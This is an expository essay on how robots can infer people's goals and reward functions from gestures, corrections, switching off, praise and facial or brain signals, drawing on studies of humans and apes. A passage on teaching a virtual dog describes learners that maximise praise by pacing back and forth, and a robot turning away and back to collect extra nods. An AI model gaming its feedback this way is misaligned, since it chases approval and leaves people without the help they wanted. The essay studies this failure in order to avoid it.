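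In *The role of joint utility and pragmatic reasoning in cooperative communication*, Yun, Stacy and Gao (2025) studied ambiguous signals in another cooperative grid game. People's choices supported the idea that senders consider what would be best for both partners. A robot that interprets requests this way may therefore need to take into account its own effort as well as the sender's gain, since a considerate sender might not ask for something that is hard for the robot to reach, such as an item on the top shelf.

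### What she could have done instead

Relevance also depends on the signals a sender could have used but didn't. Bohn and Frank (2025), in *Pragmatics as Social Inference About Intentional Action*, showed people a cartoon animal standing between two tables. One table held an unfamiliar toy (A), and the other held another A and a different toy (B). The animal turned to the table with both toys, and participants had to give it the one it wanted. If it had wanted A, it could have made this clear by turning to the table with only A, so it probably wanted B.

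A simple recursive model quantifies this inference. An observer who takes the signal literally will always pick A if the animal turns to the table with only A, and will pick A half the time if it turns to the table with both toys. An animal that wants A and chooses its signals in proportion to their success will turn to the table with both toys a third of the time (0.5 ÷ 1.5). An animal that wants B has to turn there every time. If the two goals are equally likely at the start, the probability that an animal turning to the table with both toys wants B is 1 ÷ (1 + 1/3) = 75 per cent.

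In the first experiment, 57 people chose B 81 per cent of the time when the animal only looked at the table and 77 per cent when it also pointed. Adding a spoken request for a toy with a made-up name made no reliable difference. A replication with 44 people, who each saw only one kind of signal, gave similar results.

People stopped making this inference when the animal could not have known about the alternative. They chose B 51 per cent of the time when a barrier hid the other table from the animal, and 45 per cent of the time when the toy on that table appeared only after the request. The simple model predicts 50 per cent in both cases, because an animal that doesn't know about the other table has only one way to ask for A.

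Bohn and Frank also varied whether the animal meant to turn. When a tornado spun it round and dropped it facing the two toys, people chose B 53 per cent of the time, compared with 80 per cent when it turned by itself. When it turned because a bell rang or another animal said hello, the rates fell in between and did not differ reliably from the rate for deliberate turning.

These experiments show that people can reason about alternatives without hearing any words from the sender, but not that they can work out the sender's motive in the same way. Participants in every condition read a caption with the instruction to give the animal the toy it wanted, so they only had to decide which toy that was.

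### Learning from what ends the signalling

Primatologists can't ask an ape what it meant by a gesture, so they look at what makes it stop gesturing. In *Great ape gestures*, Byrne, Cartmill and colleagues (2017) define a gesture's "apparently satisfactory outcome" as the response that the signaller seems to accept, in that it stops signalling. If an ape holds out a hand, keeps holding it out, and stops once another ape hands over some fruit, the researchers count the gesture as a request for food.

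Graham, Hobaiter and colleagues (2018), in *Bonobo and chimpanzee gestures overlap extensively in meaning*, applied this to wild bonobos over 204 days of observation. Their procedure was roughly as follows:

1. Film the apes whenever two or more come within five metres of each other.
2. Keep a gesture only if the ape turned to face the other one, waited more than a second for a response, or kept gesturing.
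3. Record what the other ape did and whether the signaller then stopped.
4. Leave out play, in which apes may use gestures without their normal meanings.
5. Add up the outcomes for each type of gesture across many apes.

The researchers found 14 outcomes for 33 types of gesture, including "climb on me", "initiate grooming" and "move away". Seventeen types had a single outcome, six had two, and ten had more. They had enough data to test 15 types statistically, and all of these except shaking an object led to a different mix of outcomes from the average gesture.

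Graham and colleagues then listed which gestures led to which outcomes in bonobos and in chimpanzees, and compared the two lists. They shuffled the lists 10,000 times under each of four sets of constraints, and no shuffled pair matched as well as the real one. This is strong evidence that the two species share many meanings as well as movements, though it doesn't show whether they inherit these meanings or arrive at them separately.

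### The flung hand

A robot could use such records as a prior over goals, starting from how often each outcome has satisfied someone who made the same gesture before. *Primate origins of discourse-managing gestures* (Patel-Grosz, Henderson and colleagues, 2023) discusses the "hand fling", a rapid movement of the hand or arm towards the recipient. Earlier researchers had recorded 39 uses by five wild chimpanzees. The satisfactory outcome was "move away" in 73 per cent of them and "stop that" in 27 per cent.

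Context can change the odds. Suppose a person flings a hand at a noisy robot vacuum cleaner on the far side of the room. If people are four times as likely to do this in that situation when they want the robot to stop as when they want it to move away, the odds shift from 73:27 in favour of moving away to 108:73 in favour of stopping. The probability that the person wants it to stop is then 60 per cent. But the original 73 per cent is a rough estimate even for chimpanzees, because it is based on only 39 uses by five animals.

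People seem to interpret the hand fling similarly. A chimpanzee specialist performed it on video as if it were a human gesture, and 77 per cent of 300 people chose "move away" from four possible meanings. In a second experiment, the four options were about conversation, and 95 per cent of 300 people chose "forget it". Both meanings seem natural, but the experiments didn't measure how often people would think of either one without a list. A robot whose list of goals came from chimpanzees could not infer that a person was withdrawing a request.

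Graham and Hobaiter (2023), in *Towards a great ape dictionary*, tested ten ape gestures on 5,656 people with no experience of working with primates. Each participant watched 20 videos of chimpanzees and bonobos and chose one of four possible meanings for each. They were right 52 per cent of the time from the video alone and 57 per cent with a one-line description of the situation, compared with 25 per cent for guessing. Shaking an object was the only gesture that participants did not identify better than chance.

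These results give some independent support to the outcome method. The method's records supplied the "correct" answers, but the videos ended before the other ape responded, so participants could not have based their answers on what happened next. Graham and Hobaiter leave open whether people inherited an understanding of these gestures or worked them out, for example because the gestures resemble the actions they ask for.

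The extra line of context helped surprisingly little, and its effect fell just short of statistical significance. Byrne and colleagues, by contrast, report that behavioural context removes almost all the ambiguity from bonobo gestures. The two findings are compatible if one written line leaves out most of what a bonobo knows about its companions, or if the videos already showed the most useful context, such as the food visible in some of them.

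### When stopping does not mean success

The outcome method assigns no meaning to a signal that fails. Graham and colleagues recorded 4,256 intentional gestures by bonobos, but only 2,463 of them, or 58 per cent, led to a satisfactory outcome. If apes often refuse a certain kind of request, the records will make that request look rarer than it is. A household robot would have the same problem with requests it can't carry out. If it can't pour coffee, no request for it to do so will lead to a satisfactory outcome.

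An ape may also stop because it has given up. Byrne and colleagues say that this is bound to produce some false outcomes, and that researchers should rely only on patterns that recur. This works if apes give up after many different responses, but not if the same wrong response regularly makes them give up. Deciding whether an ape is satisfied also takes some judgement. When two of the bonobo researchers coded the same 100 gestures, their agreement about satisfaction was 0.63 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

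*The goal of ape pointing* (Halina, Liebal and Tomasello, 2018) shows that inferring what a sender wants from when it stops gesturing can be badly misleading. The study tested whether apes point to mean "look at that" or "give me that". Twelve chimpanzees and bonobos could see grapes that were hidden from an experimenter. When an ape pointed at the grapes, the experimenter looked either at them or at the wrong place, and in both cases gave the ape nothing. Apes that only wanted her to look should have pointed less once she had looked at the grapes.

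Apes pointed more when the experimenter looked at the grapes (about 25 seconds per two-minute trial) than when she looked elsewhere (about 18 seconds). A system that interpreted less signalling as more satisfaction would conclude that they preferred the experimenter who had misunderstood them. Halina and colleagues suggest that the apes wanted her both to look at the grapes and to hand them over, so they kept trying with a person who seemed to be making progress towards that. The apes also spent more time away from the window in their second session with the experimenter who looked the wrong way, which fits the idea that they had lost hope.

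The result depends on measuring persistence by time, since how often the apes pointed didn't differ significantly between the two conditions. Stopping was a much better sign when the apes could get what they wanted. When the experimenter handed over a grape after each point, the apes did not point again in 92 per cent of cases once the grapes had run out.

An observer can learn more from how a sender reacts to a response. Byrne and colleagues describe an experiment where a keeper gave orangutans either half of the food they wanted or the wrong food. Those that got half repeated their gestures faster, while those that got the wrong food switched to different ones. If a robot brings the woman an empty mug and she mimes drinking again, it has probably understood part of her request. If she starts pointing at the kettle, it may need to reconsider. But she may also accept tea when she wanted coffee,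 just to end the exchange, and the robot then couldn't detect the mistake from her behaviour.

### Gestures that change meaning between cultures

Adding up outcomes across individuals makes sense only if they use a gesture in the same way. This seems a reasonable assumption for apes. Byrne and colleagues report that the meaning of a gesture doesn't depend on which chimpanzee or bonobo makes it, and that the repertoires of chimpanzees at different sites are nearly identical. But Graham and Hobaiter point out that human gestures vary a great deal between cultures. If a hand sign is approving in one country and insulting in another, a robot that combined data from both would learn that the sign is ambiguous, even though the people who use it don't find it ambiguous.

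Culture can also affect the tone of a gesture without changing its basic meaning. Patel-Grosz and colleagues say that native speakers of British, Canadian and American English find the "forget it" hand fling quite rude, whereas German speakers find it natural. Many cultures have gestures of pushing or brushing something away, often used to reject or refuse something. A robot that learned from English speakers might therefore recognize that a German speaker was turning down its suggestion, but wrongly infer that he was angry.

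A robot could keep separate records for each culture, household or person, but each would contain fewer examples. Relevance helps with gestures such as pointing, whose meaning people mostly work out from the situation, but less with conventional signs, because knowing that the sender had a good reason to make a sign doesn't reveal what it stands for.

### What a machine needs for each method

Relevance reasoning can interpret a gesture the first time a robot sees it, but the robot has to know what it would have done without the signal, what the sender knows and expects, and how much she would gain from each change of plan. Her gain depends on her preferences, which the robot is trying to discover. In the Wumpus game, Jiang and colleagues told both agents what everything was worth. The computation also grows quickly. They had to solve the hunter's planning problem again at each stage of the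 recursive reasoning, which limited them to three hiding places and three squares for the hunter to explore.

A robot can learn from outcomes without a theory of what the sender thinks, but it has to recognise the same gesture on different occasions, classify the responses, and tell whether the sender is satisfied or has just given up. It also needs many examples, and collecting them by trial and error could cause damage. If the woman is pointing at the mug to warn about its handle, the robot may break the handle before it discovers what would have satisfied her. A safer approach is to watch how people respond to one another's gestures, as primatologists do with apes.

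The methods also suit different motives. Jiang and colleagues define a pointing gesture as valuable only if it improves what the observer does, so pointing at a passing train to share the excitement would have no value. The outcome method could handle this case if the robot noticed that children stop pointing once somebody looks and smiles. It would struggle with warnings, because the sender often wants the observer to leave something alone, which looks the same as ignoring the signal.

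A robot can use past outcomes to set starting odds for each meaning of a familiar gesture, then adjust them according to what the sender would gain from each meaning in the current situation. Suppose the robot offers the woman coffee and she flings a hand towards the robot. Past outcomes suggest that she wants it to move away, but the offer makes "no, thank you" more likely.

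## Turning a gesture into evidence about a reward function

Suppose the robot has correctly inferred that the woman is pointing at a mug because she wants it. It can fetch that mug, but it can't yet choose another one tomorrow, when the first is in the dishwasher. To do that, it needs a reward function that reflects why she preferred the first mug, for instance by scoring clean mugs above dirty ones.

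### Choices and what they lead to

Jeon and colleagues propose that a robot can interpret many kinds of human behaviour as a "reward-rational choice". Their recipe has two ingredients. The choice set, C, contains every signal the person could have given. The grounding, ψ (psi), maps each signal to what the robot would do in response. The robot needs a grounding because a reward function scores the robot's behaviour and can't score a gesture or a sentence directly. People are then more likely to give signals that lead to better outcomes:

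P(signal | reward) = exp(β × r(ψ(signal))) ÷ Σ exp(β × r(ψ(c)))

Here r is the reward function the robot is considering, and the sum runs over every signal c in the choice set. This is the noisy-rational rule again, with the reward of a signal's outcome in place of the value of an action. If a signal could lead to several outcomes, the robot uses their average reward. It then applies Bayes' rule to update its beliefs about r.

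The same formula covers feedback that looks very different on the surface:

- **Comparisons.** A person watches two trajectories, meaning two complete courses of robot behaviour, and picks the better one. The choice set contains those two trajectories, and each one grounds to itself.
- **Corrections.** A person pushes a moving robot arm to a new position. The choice set contains every push she could have given. A push grounds to the original path, bent smoothly through the new position, with the same start and end.
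- **Switching off.** The choice set contains pressing the button and leaving it alone. Pressing it grounds to what the robot has done so far, followed by standing still. Leaving it alone grounds to the rest of the robot's plan.

If someone switches a robot off, the robot can infer that standing still was probably better than what it was about to do, and avoid similar plans in future.

Jeon and colleagues don't work through any gestures, but it is easy to write down plausible entries for three common ones.

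| Gesture | Choice set | Grounding |
|---|---|---|
| Point | Pointing at any object she can see, or not pointing | The robot brings that object, or carries on |
| Raised palm | Raising a palm, or not | The robot stops where it is, or carries on |
| Beckoning hand | Beckoning, waving the robot away, or neither | The robot comes to her, moves away, or carries on |

Each grounding in the table is an interpretation of the gesture. The raised palm looks like an off switch, but it could also mean "wait". If it does, it grounds to a pause followed by the original plan, and the robot should infer that its timing was bad, not its plan. Beckoning doesn't specify a route, so it grounds to all the paths that end near the person beckoning, and the robot learns little about which one she prefers.

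### Three mugs

A small example shows how much the inference depends on the grounding. Mug A is clean and far away, mug B is dirty and near, and mug C is clean and near. The robot considers two reward functions equally likely. One assigns 2 to clean mugs and 0 to dirty ones, and the other assigns 2 to near mugs and 0 to far ones. The woman has to point at one of the three mugs, and β is 1.

She points at A. If pointing means "bring this", a person who cares about cleanliness would point at A with probability

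e² ÷ (e² + 1 + e²) = 7.39 ÷ 15.78 ≈ 0.47

because A and C both suit her. A person who cares about nearness would do so with probability 1 ÷ 15.78 ≈ 0.06. The probability that she cares about cleanliness rises from 0.5 to 0.47 ÷ (0.47 + 0.06) ≈ 0.88.

If pointing means "take this away", the values change sign, because she loses whatever the mug was worth to her. Someone who cares about nearness would then usually point at A, the only mug she wouldn't mind losing.

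| What a point means | Chance of pointing at A if she cares about cleanliness | Chance if she cares about nearness | Probability that she cares about cleanliness |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Bring this" | 0.47 | 0.06 | 0.88 |
| "Take this away" | 0.11 | 0.79 | 0.12 |
| Either, with even odds | 0.29 | 0.43 | 0.40 |

The finger, the mug and the candidate reward functions are the same in every row. Changing only the grounding changes the answer from 0.88 to 0.12, so most of the information comes from the grounding. A robot with a fixed grounding can therefore become confident in the opposite of what is true.

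The robot should therefore treat the grounding as another unknown and infer it together with the reward function. If it starts out giving "bring this" and "take this away" equal odds, the probability of cleanliness is 0.40 rather than 0.50, because the point is also evidence about its own meaning. Someone who values nearness would be very likely to choose mug A for removal, so the point raises the probability of "take this away" from 50 to 63 per cent. The point favours cleanliness only if the robot starts out more than 63 per cent sure of "bring this". If it starts out 90 per cent sure, the probability of cleanliness is 0.76.

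A gesture can also help with grounding while revealing nothing about the reward. Suppose she had pointed at C first. C is equally good under both reward functions, so the robot would still have considered them equally likely. But people rarely want to get rid of a mug that is both clean and near, so the probability of "bring this" would have risen to 0.81. If she then pointed at A and meant the same thing both times, the probability that she cares about cleanliness would be 0.67 instead of 0.40.

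### Signals she could not have given

The robot also has to guess the choice set. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2021) describes a shopper who buys expensive peanuts because the flashy packet is the only one she notices. A robot that assumes she also considered the cheaper packet will conclude that she likes flashy packaging and high prices. In the kitchen, the woman might point at mug B only because a cereal box hides A and C from her. Her gesture then gives no evidence about her preferences, but a robot that includes all three mugs in the choice set would be 88 per cent confident that she cares about nearness.

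Freedman and colleagues measured the harm caused by a wrong choice set, using simulated people who demonstrated routes across four grids, each with a goal to reach and lava to avoid. They tested five ways the robot's assumed choice set could differ from the person's real one, with 24 trials of each. They scored the robot by its regret, the reward it lost compared with a robot that knew the real choice set. Median regret was zero for every kind of error, so a wrong choice set often did no harm.

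The exceptions were severe. When each choice set contained routes that the other lacked, and only the robot's contained the best route, regret averaged 2.06 and reached 24.7. In the worst cases, the person picked the least bad of several poor routes, which was also the worst route in the robot's set. The robot then inferred that she preferred long routes and crossing lava. When the robot's set contained all the person's routes plus some better ones, average regret was only 0.23.

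Freedman and colleagues therefore suggest that designers err towards giving the robot a large choice set. A large set helps because it includes the options the person turned down, at least one of which is no better than what she chose. It doesn't help when she had only one option, as with the hidden mugs.

With gestures, the formula also has to sum over every mime a person might invent, and nobody can list them all the way a designer can list the objects on a table. The answer then depends on how finely the robot divides gestures up. If it lists three ways of asking for mug B (a finger, an open hand and a nod) and one way of asking for each of the others, the same point at A gives a probability of 0.93 for cleanliness instead of 0.88, even though the woman's preferences and behaviour haven't changed.

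### When nobody gestures

If the choice set includes doing nothing, the robot learns about a person's reward function whenever they keep still. Suppose the robot is reaching for mug B, and the woman could redirect it by pointing at any of the three mugs. If she does nothing, that choice grounds to the robot bringing B, and the formula gives a probability of 0.84 that she cares about nearness.

That is reasonable only if she is watching. If there is a 50% chance that she isn't watching, the probability falls to 0.55. It would fall further if she found pointing tiresome or didn't know that the robot understood it. A robot that treated every second without a gesture as new evidence of approval could become very confident about preferences she doesn't have.

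The moment when a person intervenes is better evidence. *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences* (Wang, 2026) analysed 876 corrections from 120 people supervising a robot arm as it picked up and placed objects. One model learned from how people corrected the arm, treating each step of the corrected path as better than the step it replaced. Another learned from when people intervened, assuming that they had found the robot's behaviour steadily worse up to that point.

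Wang tested how well both models inferred where the person wanted the object to go, using an error measure that is zero for a perfect match. The model that learned from how people intervened scored 0.07, and the one that learned from when they intervened scored 0.16. The second model was better at predicting how soon a correction would come, with an average error of about 0.9 seconds, compared with about 1.2 seconds for the first. A combined model did about as well as the better one on each task, but not significantly better.

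So timing contains information about what people want, and the timing of a raised palm is presumably informative too. But every run in the analysis included a correction, so the results don't show what a robot should infer when somebody watches it finish without intervening.

### Gestures about how to do something

A person who pats the air with a flat hand while a robot pours coffee probably wants it to pour more slowly. The formalism can handle this gesture the way it handles language. Jeon and colleagues ground "Avoid the rug" to all the paths that stay off the rug, each equally likely. We could likewise ground patting the air to all the ways of pouring more slowly than the robot is now.

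Taken literally, that includes not pouring at all. Jeon and colleagues discuss the same issue with the instruction "Do not go into the water", which a robot could obey by never moving. The choice set solves the problem in both cases, because a person who wanted the robot to stop altogether would probably have said so or raised a palm.

A harder problem arises if the robot's candidate reward functions don't include speed. In the three-mug example, both functions depend only on which mug the robot brings, so each gives fast and slow pouring the same reward. Patting the air is then equally probable under both, however vigorously she does it, and the odds don't change. To learn from such a gesture, the robot needs reward functions that include speed. It would also have to decide whether "slower" applies to this cup, to hot drinks or to everything it does.

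### Learning from several kinds of feedback

Over a week, one person might point at a mug, push the robot's arm aside and switch the robot off. Jeon and colleagues combine these signals by multiplying their likelihoods, each with its own choice set, grounding and β. This assumes the signals are independent once the reward function is fixed.

The assumption fails when the person chooses which kind of feedback to give, because that choice is informative too. If she switches a robot off when she could have corrected it, that suggests no correction would have been good enough. Jeon and colleagues call the choice of feedback a "meta-choice". In their tests in a simulated grid with lava, a robot that accounted for this choice learned more from the same feedback. But when the simulated person picked the kind of feedback at random, the robot did badly because it assumed she had chosen it for a reason.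 A person with a tray in one hand may raise the other palm only because it's the easiest signal to give.

Combining more kinds of feedback does not always produce a better reward function. In *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*, Metz, Geiszl and colleagues (2025) simulated six kinds: ratings, comparisons, demonstrations, corrections, descriptions that give a score to a type of situation, and comparisons between such descriptions. They trained a reward model on each kind, then used it to train programs in ten environments, including walking robots and motorway driving. The two descriptive kinds generally worked best, but demonstrations worked best in a swimming task. Averaging all six reward models worked as well as the best single kind for one running robot, but no better than the average single kind for a walking robot.

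Metz and colleagues also found that a learned reward function's correlation with the true one poorly predicted how well the resulting program performed. Testing whether a robot has understood someone's preferences therefore requires observing how it acts on them.

### Choosing where to give feedback

Pointing at mug C could not show whether the person valued cleanliness or nearness. If the clean mugs in a kitchen are always the near ones, no amount of pointing at mugs there can show which. Larian, Lin and colleagues (2026) prove more generally, in *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning*, that if one environment lacks some of the contrasts that matter elsewhere, even unlimited feedback there leaves the reward function ambiguous.

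Their method, HSCOT, selects a few environments that together offer as many different contrasts as possible, then selects the feedback to give in each. They tested it on two sets of 50 simulated grids, one with lava, and held back ten grids from each set for testing. The learned reward functions produced zero regret on the held-back grids in the simpler set and almost none in the lava set. The same amount of feedback spread at random left clear regret in both.

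How much a robot could learn depended on the kind of feedback. When feedback was limited to five pieces in one grid, demonstrations narrowed down the reward function most, because each one rules out many alternatives. Comparisons did so when feedback was unlimited. Emergency stops, the closest equivalent to a raised palm, left the most ambiguity in both cases. HSCOT needed an average of 12.0 grids with emergency stops to cover all the contrasts in the lava set, compared with 5.5 with demonstrations.

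Even so, randomly chosen stops taught the robot more than randomly chosen comparisons in the lava grids, since the stops tended to come just before it stepped into lava. A raised palm may be similarly useful when it comes right before a mistake. But Larian and colleagues simulated an ideal teacher, who knew the true reward function and never made an error, so their results don't show how much a robot would learn from a person in a kitchen.

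### Moving the laptop instead of the robot

Corrections are ambiguous in a similar way to pointing. When a person drags a robot arm away from a laptop, she also moves it away from the edge of the table, lengthens its path and changes its posture. Any of these could be what she wanted. In *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning*, Ngui, McBeth and Amato (2026) suggest letting her edit the scene instead. The robot repeats the same movement, and she rearranges the objects until that movement is acceptable. Since the robot's motion hasn't changed, only the objects she moved can explain the improvement.

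They tested this with a cup next to the laptop, where the robot had to avoid only the laptop. None of their models could use corrections to the robot's path to identify which object mattered. When edits to the scene moved the laptop away and left the cup in place, a model that received each object's position relative to the robot's hand learned to avoid roughly the right area. Two models that had to infer the spatial relations avoided too wide an area, and an earlier method failed to connect the preference with the laptop.

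In the formalism, the choice set for an edit is narrower than the one for a push because it contains only arrangements of objects. Pointing at the laptop and then raising a palm might identify the laptop just as well with less effort, but the robot would have to infer what the gesture refers to, which an edit makes explicit. Ngui and colleagues created all the examples themselves and have yet to find out how other people choose between correcting the robot and correcting the scene.

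### Which experiments used real gestures

Almost none of this work involved a person gesturing. Jeon, Freedman, Metz, Larian and their colleagues simulated the human feedback in their experiments. Wang's study had 120 human participants, but they corrected a robot's movement. *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026) had 12 people correct a robot in words. Its method, FLEX, had learned the user's reward by the end of the sequence of corrections, while competing methods got worse as they picked up irrelevant features. That is encouraging for imprecise human feedback in general, but words usually make the grounding much clearer than pointing does.

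*Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (Metz, Lindner and colleagues, 2024) includes gestures among the ways people can communicate with a learning system, in a classification based on 141 papers. Their inclusion does not show that a robot can learn a reward function from them.

*GIVE* (2026) does work with human gestures. It estimates the positions of the joints in a person's hand, extends a ray from the index finger if the person is pointing, and draws both onto the camera image that the robot's control model receives. A separate step produces a description of what the person intends. The robot uses the marked image and the description to decide which object to handle and what to do with it. In effect, *GIVE* infers a grounding, which the three-mug example suggests is the more important part, but it does so for the present request and does not estimate a reward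 function.

An experiment could join the two steps. In one kitchen, people would point at mugs they wanted the robot to bring or clear away, without saying which action they meant. The robot would then have to predict which mugs they wanted in a second kitchen, where the clean mugs were in a different place.

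## Approval, disapproval and facial reactions as reward

When the robot puts the mug down in front of the woman, she may nod, or she may wince because it landed hard. Either reaction is evidence of how well the robot did. But training the robot to maximize a score that counts a nod as +1 and a wince as −1 causes problems with both reactions, for different reasons.

A nod, a thumbs-up and a shaken head are messages the woman chooses to send to the robot, so it can ask why she sent a particular message rather than another or none. She doesn't choose to wince, so the robot should instead ask what caused it. The cause may have been the mug, but it may also have been her back or something she had just read on her phone.

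A missing reaction means different things depending on whether the reaction is usually deliberate, like a nod, or involuntary, like a wince. If someone is watching and usually nods when things go well, a missing nod hints that something is wrong. A missing wince is weaker evidence that all is well, since many people keep a straight face. Involuntary reactions are also harder to match to events. Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2020) point out in *The EMPATHIC Framework for Task Learning from Implicit Human Feedback* that a reaction may come after a variable delay, or before the event if the person sees it coming. They also cite research suggesting that people use facial expressions partly to influence others, which blurs the distinction between deliberate and involuntary reactions, since someone may let a wince last longer because the robot is looking.

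### Praise as a message

On a traditional view in psychology, praise and punishment work by reinforcement. The learner adjusts its behaviour to get more of what it likes and less of what it dislikes from the teacher. In *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements*, Ho, Cushman and colleagues (2019) tested this view against the alternative that people use praise to tell the learner which actions are correct.

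Participants taught a virtual dog to cross a grid of nine squares to reach a house. The correct route was four steps along a path, avoiding four squares of garden. After each step, participants chose a response on a scale from a mild electric shock (−1), through scolding, doing nothing and praise, to a few treats (+1).

The two views imply different feedback. Suppose the owner gives the dog 1 for every step towards the house and −0.5 for every step back. A dog that walks straight there collects 4. Each time it steps back and then forward again, it gains another 0.5, so a dog earns the most by pacing up and down the path and never going in. Ho and colleagues call this a positive reward cycle. A teacher who thought of praise as an incentive could easily prevent it by rewarding only the arrival, or by punishing backward steps at least as heavily as she rewards forward ones.

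In the first experiment, 39 participants responded to single steps by 24 different dogs, and 36 of them gave feedback that contained a positive reward cycle. The kind of feedback made no detectable difference, so people apparently use even physical rewards to communicate. Cycles appeared in the responses of 36 of 40 people whose scale had only physical rewards and punishments, such as biscuits and shocks, and 35 of 40 whose scale had only praise and scolding.

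Perhaps they would have changed their approach if they had seen a dog exploit it. To find out, Ho and colleagues had 540 people, in three versions of the experiment, train learners that responded to their feedback. Some learners maximised the feedback. The others used it to infer what the teacher wanted:

P(target | feedback) ∝ P(target) × P(feedback 1 | action 1, target) × P(feedback 2 | action 2, target) × …

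Here the learner infers the behaviour the teacher has in mind. If the teacher praises a step towards the house and scolds a step away from it, "go to the house" explains both responses, while "pace up and down" explains only the praise.

Participants taught both kinds of learner to stay on the path, but were much more successful at getting the inferring learners to finish. The maximisers tended to loop, and those that were better at maximising were generally harder to train. Participants did not respond by cutting the praise for intermediate steps, and in one version they gave more of it to the learners best equipped to exploit it. Simulated teachers that used feedback as an incentive could train every kind of learner, so the task itself was not the obstacle.

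People praise less as a learner improves. In another experiment, after a dog had done the task perfectly for seven days in a row, the total feedback for a six-step loop was no longer significantly above zero. This weakens the claim that people always create loops, although a teacher who uses praise to communicate would presumably also praise less once she had nothing new to say.

*Punishment: Incentive or Communication?* reports that people expected a punishment that sent a message, at no cost to the offender, to work as well as one that imposed a cost.

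A robot that turns towards the table with a mug and gets a nod should infer that the table is the right place to go. If it maximised nods instead, it would have a reason to turn away and back again to get another. It still has to work out what the person's nods mean, because people in the first experiment gave feedback in at least two ways. Fifteen people praised correct steps and punished incorrect ones. Another 16 praised the dog for being on the path, even when it was walking the wrong way. A learner that expected the first kind of feedback would take the second group's praise as an instruction to turn round.

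How people interpret feedback can also depend on what they think the teacher knows. Ho and colleagues cite studies by Meyer in which people who thought the teacher already knew their ability took praise as a bad sign and criticism as a good one. A thumbs-up for a very easy task, such as carrying a spoon across the kitchen, may therefore not be a compliment.

### Faces that nobody was posing

Earlier systems that learned from facial expressions typically asked people to teach with their faces, which made the expressions deliberate communication. Cui and colleagues wanted reactions people would have anyway. They showed 17 people a game in which a bus drove around a grid, gaining 6 points for picking up a passenger and losing 1 for hitting a roadblock and 5 for hitting a parked car. The bus followed routes the researchers deliberately made imperfect. Participants' pay depended on the bus's score,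 so they had a reason to care, but the researchers told them only that their reactions were being recorded for research.

Software extracted facial movements and head pose from the video. A neural network then took a short window of these measurements, including some from after each event, and predicted the probability that the event was worth each of +6, −1 and −5. The network received no information about the game itself, such as the buses and passengers, so it could also be used for another task.

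Six authors first tried the task themselves, with the objects disguised. Each watched the participants' faces and ranked the three types of object by value. They scored the rankings with Kendall's τ (tau), which is 1 for the correct order, −1 for the reverse and 0 on average for guessing. The average score was 0.21, and only one author, who scored 0.57, did significantly better than chance. The faces evidently contained some information, but most of the six could not extract much of it.

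The network ranked the objects significantly better than chance on game episodes held out from training. In a live test with ten new people, the system used each person's facial reactions to update the probabilities of the objects' possible values, and the bus drove according to the most likely ones. It did better than a random driver with nine of the ten people. With seven, the values rated most likely at the end of the session would lead to optimal driving.

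In the last test, 14 of the original participants watched a robot arm sort rubbish. Recycling a can earned 2 points, recycling anything else lost 1, and leaving the bin empty earned 0. The network, which had learned only from the bus game, scored how positively people reacted to eight recorded movements. Averaging these scores over all participants gave a ranking with a τ of 0.70.

This is evidence that reactions carry over between tasks, but the conditions were easier than a robot would face in a home. The ranking combined reactions from many people, whereas a household robot may have only one person's. The participants had also contributed to the training data, so the network was not tested on a new task and new people at once. And they sat in an isolated room with nothing else to look at. In a kitchen, the robot would also have to work out whether a person was reacting to it or to something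 else.

### What has followed

More recent studies have found that people's reactions often reveal very little. In *Why Robots Are Bad at Detecting Their Mistakes* (Janssens, De Bock and colleagues, 2025), 40 people each had six conversations about recipes with a robot scripted to interrupt, make irrelevant comments, and say too much or too little. After each exchange, they pressed a button to say whether the robot had made a mistake. The labels therefore reflect what the users noticed, whereas earlier studies mostly relied on outside judges or the researchers' intentions.

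The researchers measured performance by the chance that a model would give a higher score to a random exchange with a mistake than to a random one without. Their best model scored 0.48, slightly below the 0.50 expected from guessing. The same design scored 0.78 on short internet clips of people looking obviously confused, so it could detect confusion when it was visible on the face. Seventeen human judges who watched silent clips of the conversations did not agree with one another at all. They were right 56 per cent of the time, but would have been right 70 per cent of the time if they had always answered "no mistake".

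Janssens and colleagues conclude that people who notice a robot's mistake often don't show it. They acknowledge that people may not have bothered to react visibly because they had the button and because the robot never responded to their faces. Little depended on the recipes either, whereas the people watching the bus had money at stake.

A recurring research competition has made the problem more realistic by using ordinary webcam recordings. *ERR@HRI 3.0 Challenge* (Parreira, Spitale and colleagues, 2026) describes its latest edition, which had two main tasks. In the first, a system had to tell from a person's face whether they were watching a video of a failure or an uneventful one. The organisers' model had a balanced accuracy of 50.4 per cent, where guessing gives 50. In the second, people watched a scene that stopped before the outcome, and the system had to detect whether they expected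 it to end badly. The organisers' model scored 0.56 on the measure that Janssens and colleagues used. Three teams entered, and each beat the organisers' model on at least one task, though the organisers' scores were low.

Better sensors and personal training data may help. Parreira, Bremers and colleagues (2025), in *Why the face?*, reconstructed facial expressions using a neckband camera pointed up at the wearer's chin. Their system detected reactions to failures better than standard methods that used a front-facing camera, and worked especially well on people whose reactions were already in its training data. A household robot might therefore need examples of the residents' reactions before it could interpret them well.

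Other researchers have studied reactions beyond facial expressions. In *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference*, Chang, Gomez and colleagues (2026) recorded 59 people's mouse movements and gaze while they read answers from language models. Adding these signals raised a reward model's accuracy from 55 to 64 per cent when predicting which answers people preferred.

Brain signals are about as close to purely involuntary feedback as a robot can get. *Aligning Humans and Robots via Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Human Feedback* (2025) used them to train a simulated robot arm to move objects around obstacles. The arm did about as well as one trained with a detailed hand-written reward. In *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning via Error-Related Human Brain Signals* (2025), feedback decoded from 12 people's brain signals sped up learning in nearly every case, even when the decoder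 was only moderately accurate. *Towards Reinforcement Learning from Neural Feedback* (2025) used light to measure brain activity and distinguished several levels of performance, whereas much of the earlier work had only sorted performance into good and bad.

These signals are useful because people produce them without trying, which also means people cannot easily withhold them. Cui and colleagues warn that someone could record people's reactions to advertisements or political messages without consent and use the recordings to make the messages more persuasive.

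### When the reaction becomes the goal

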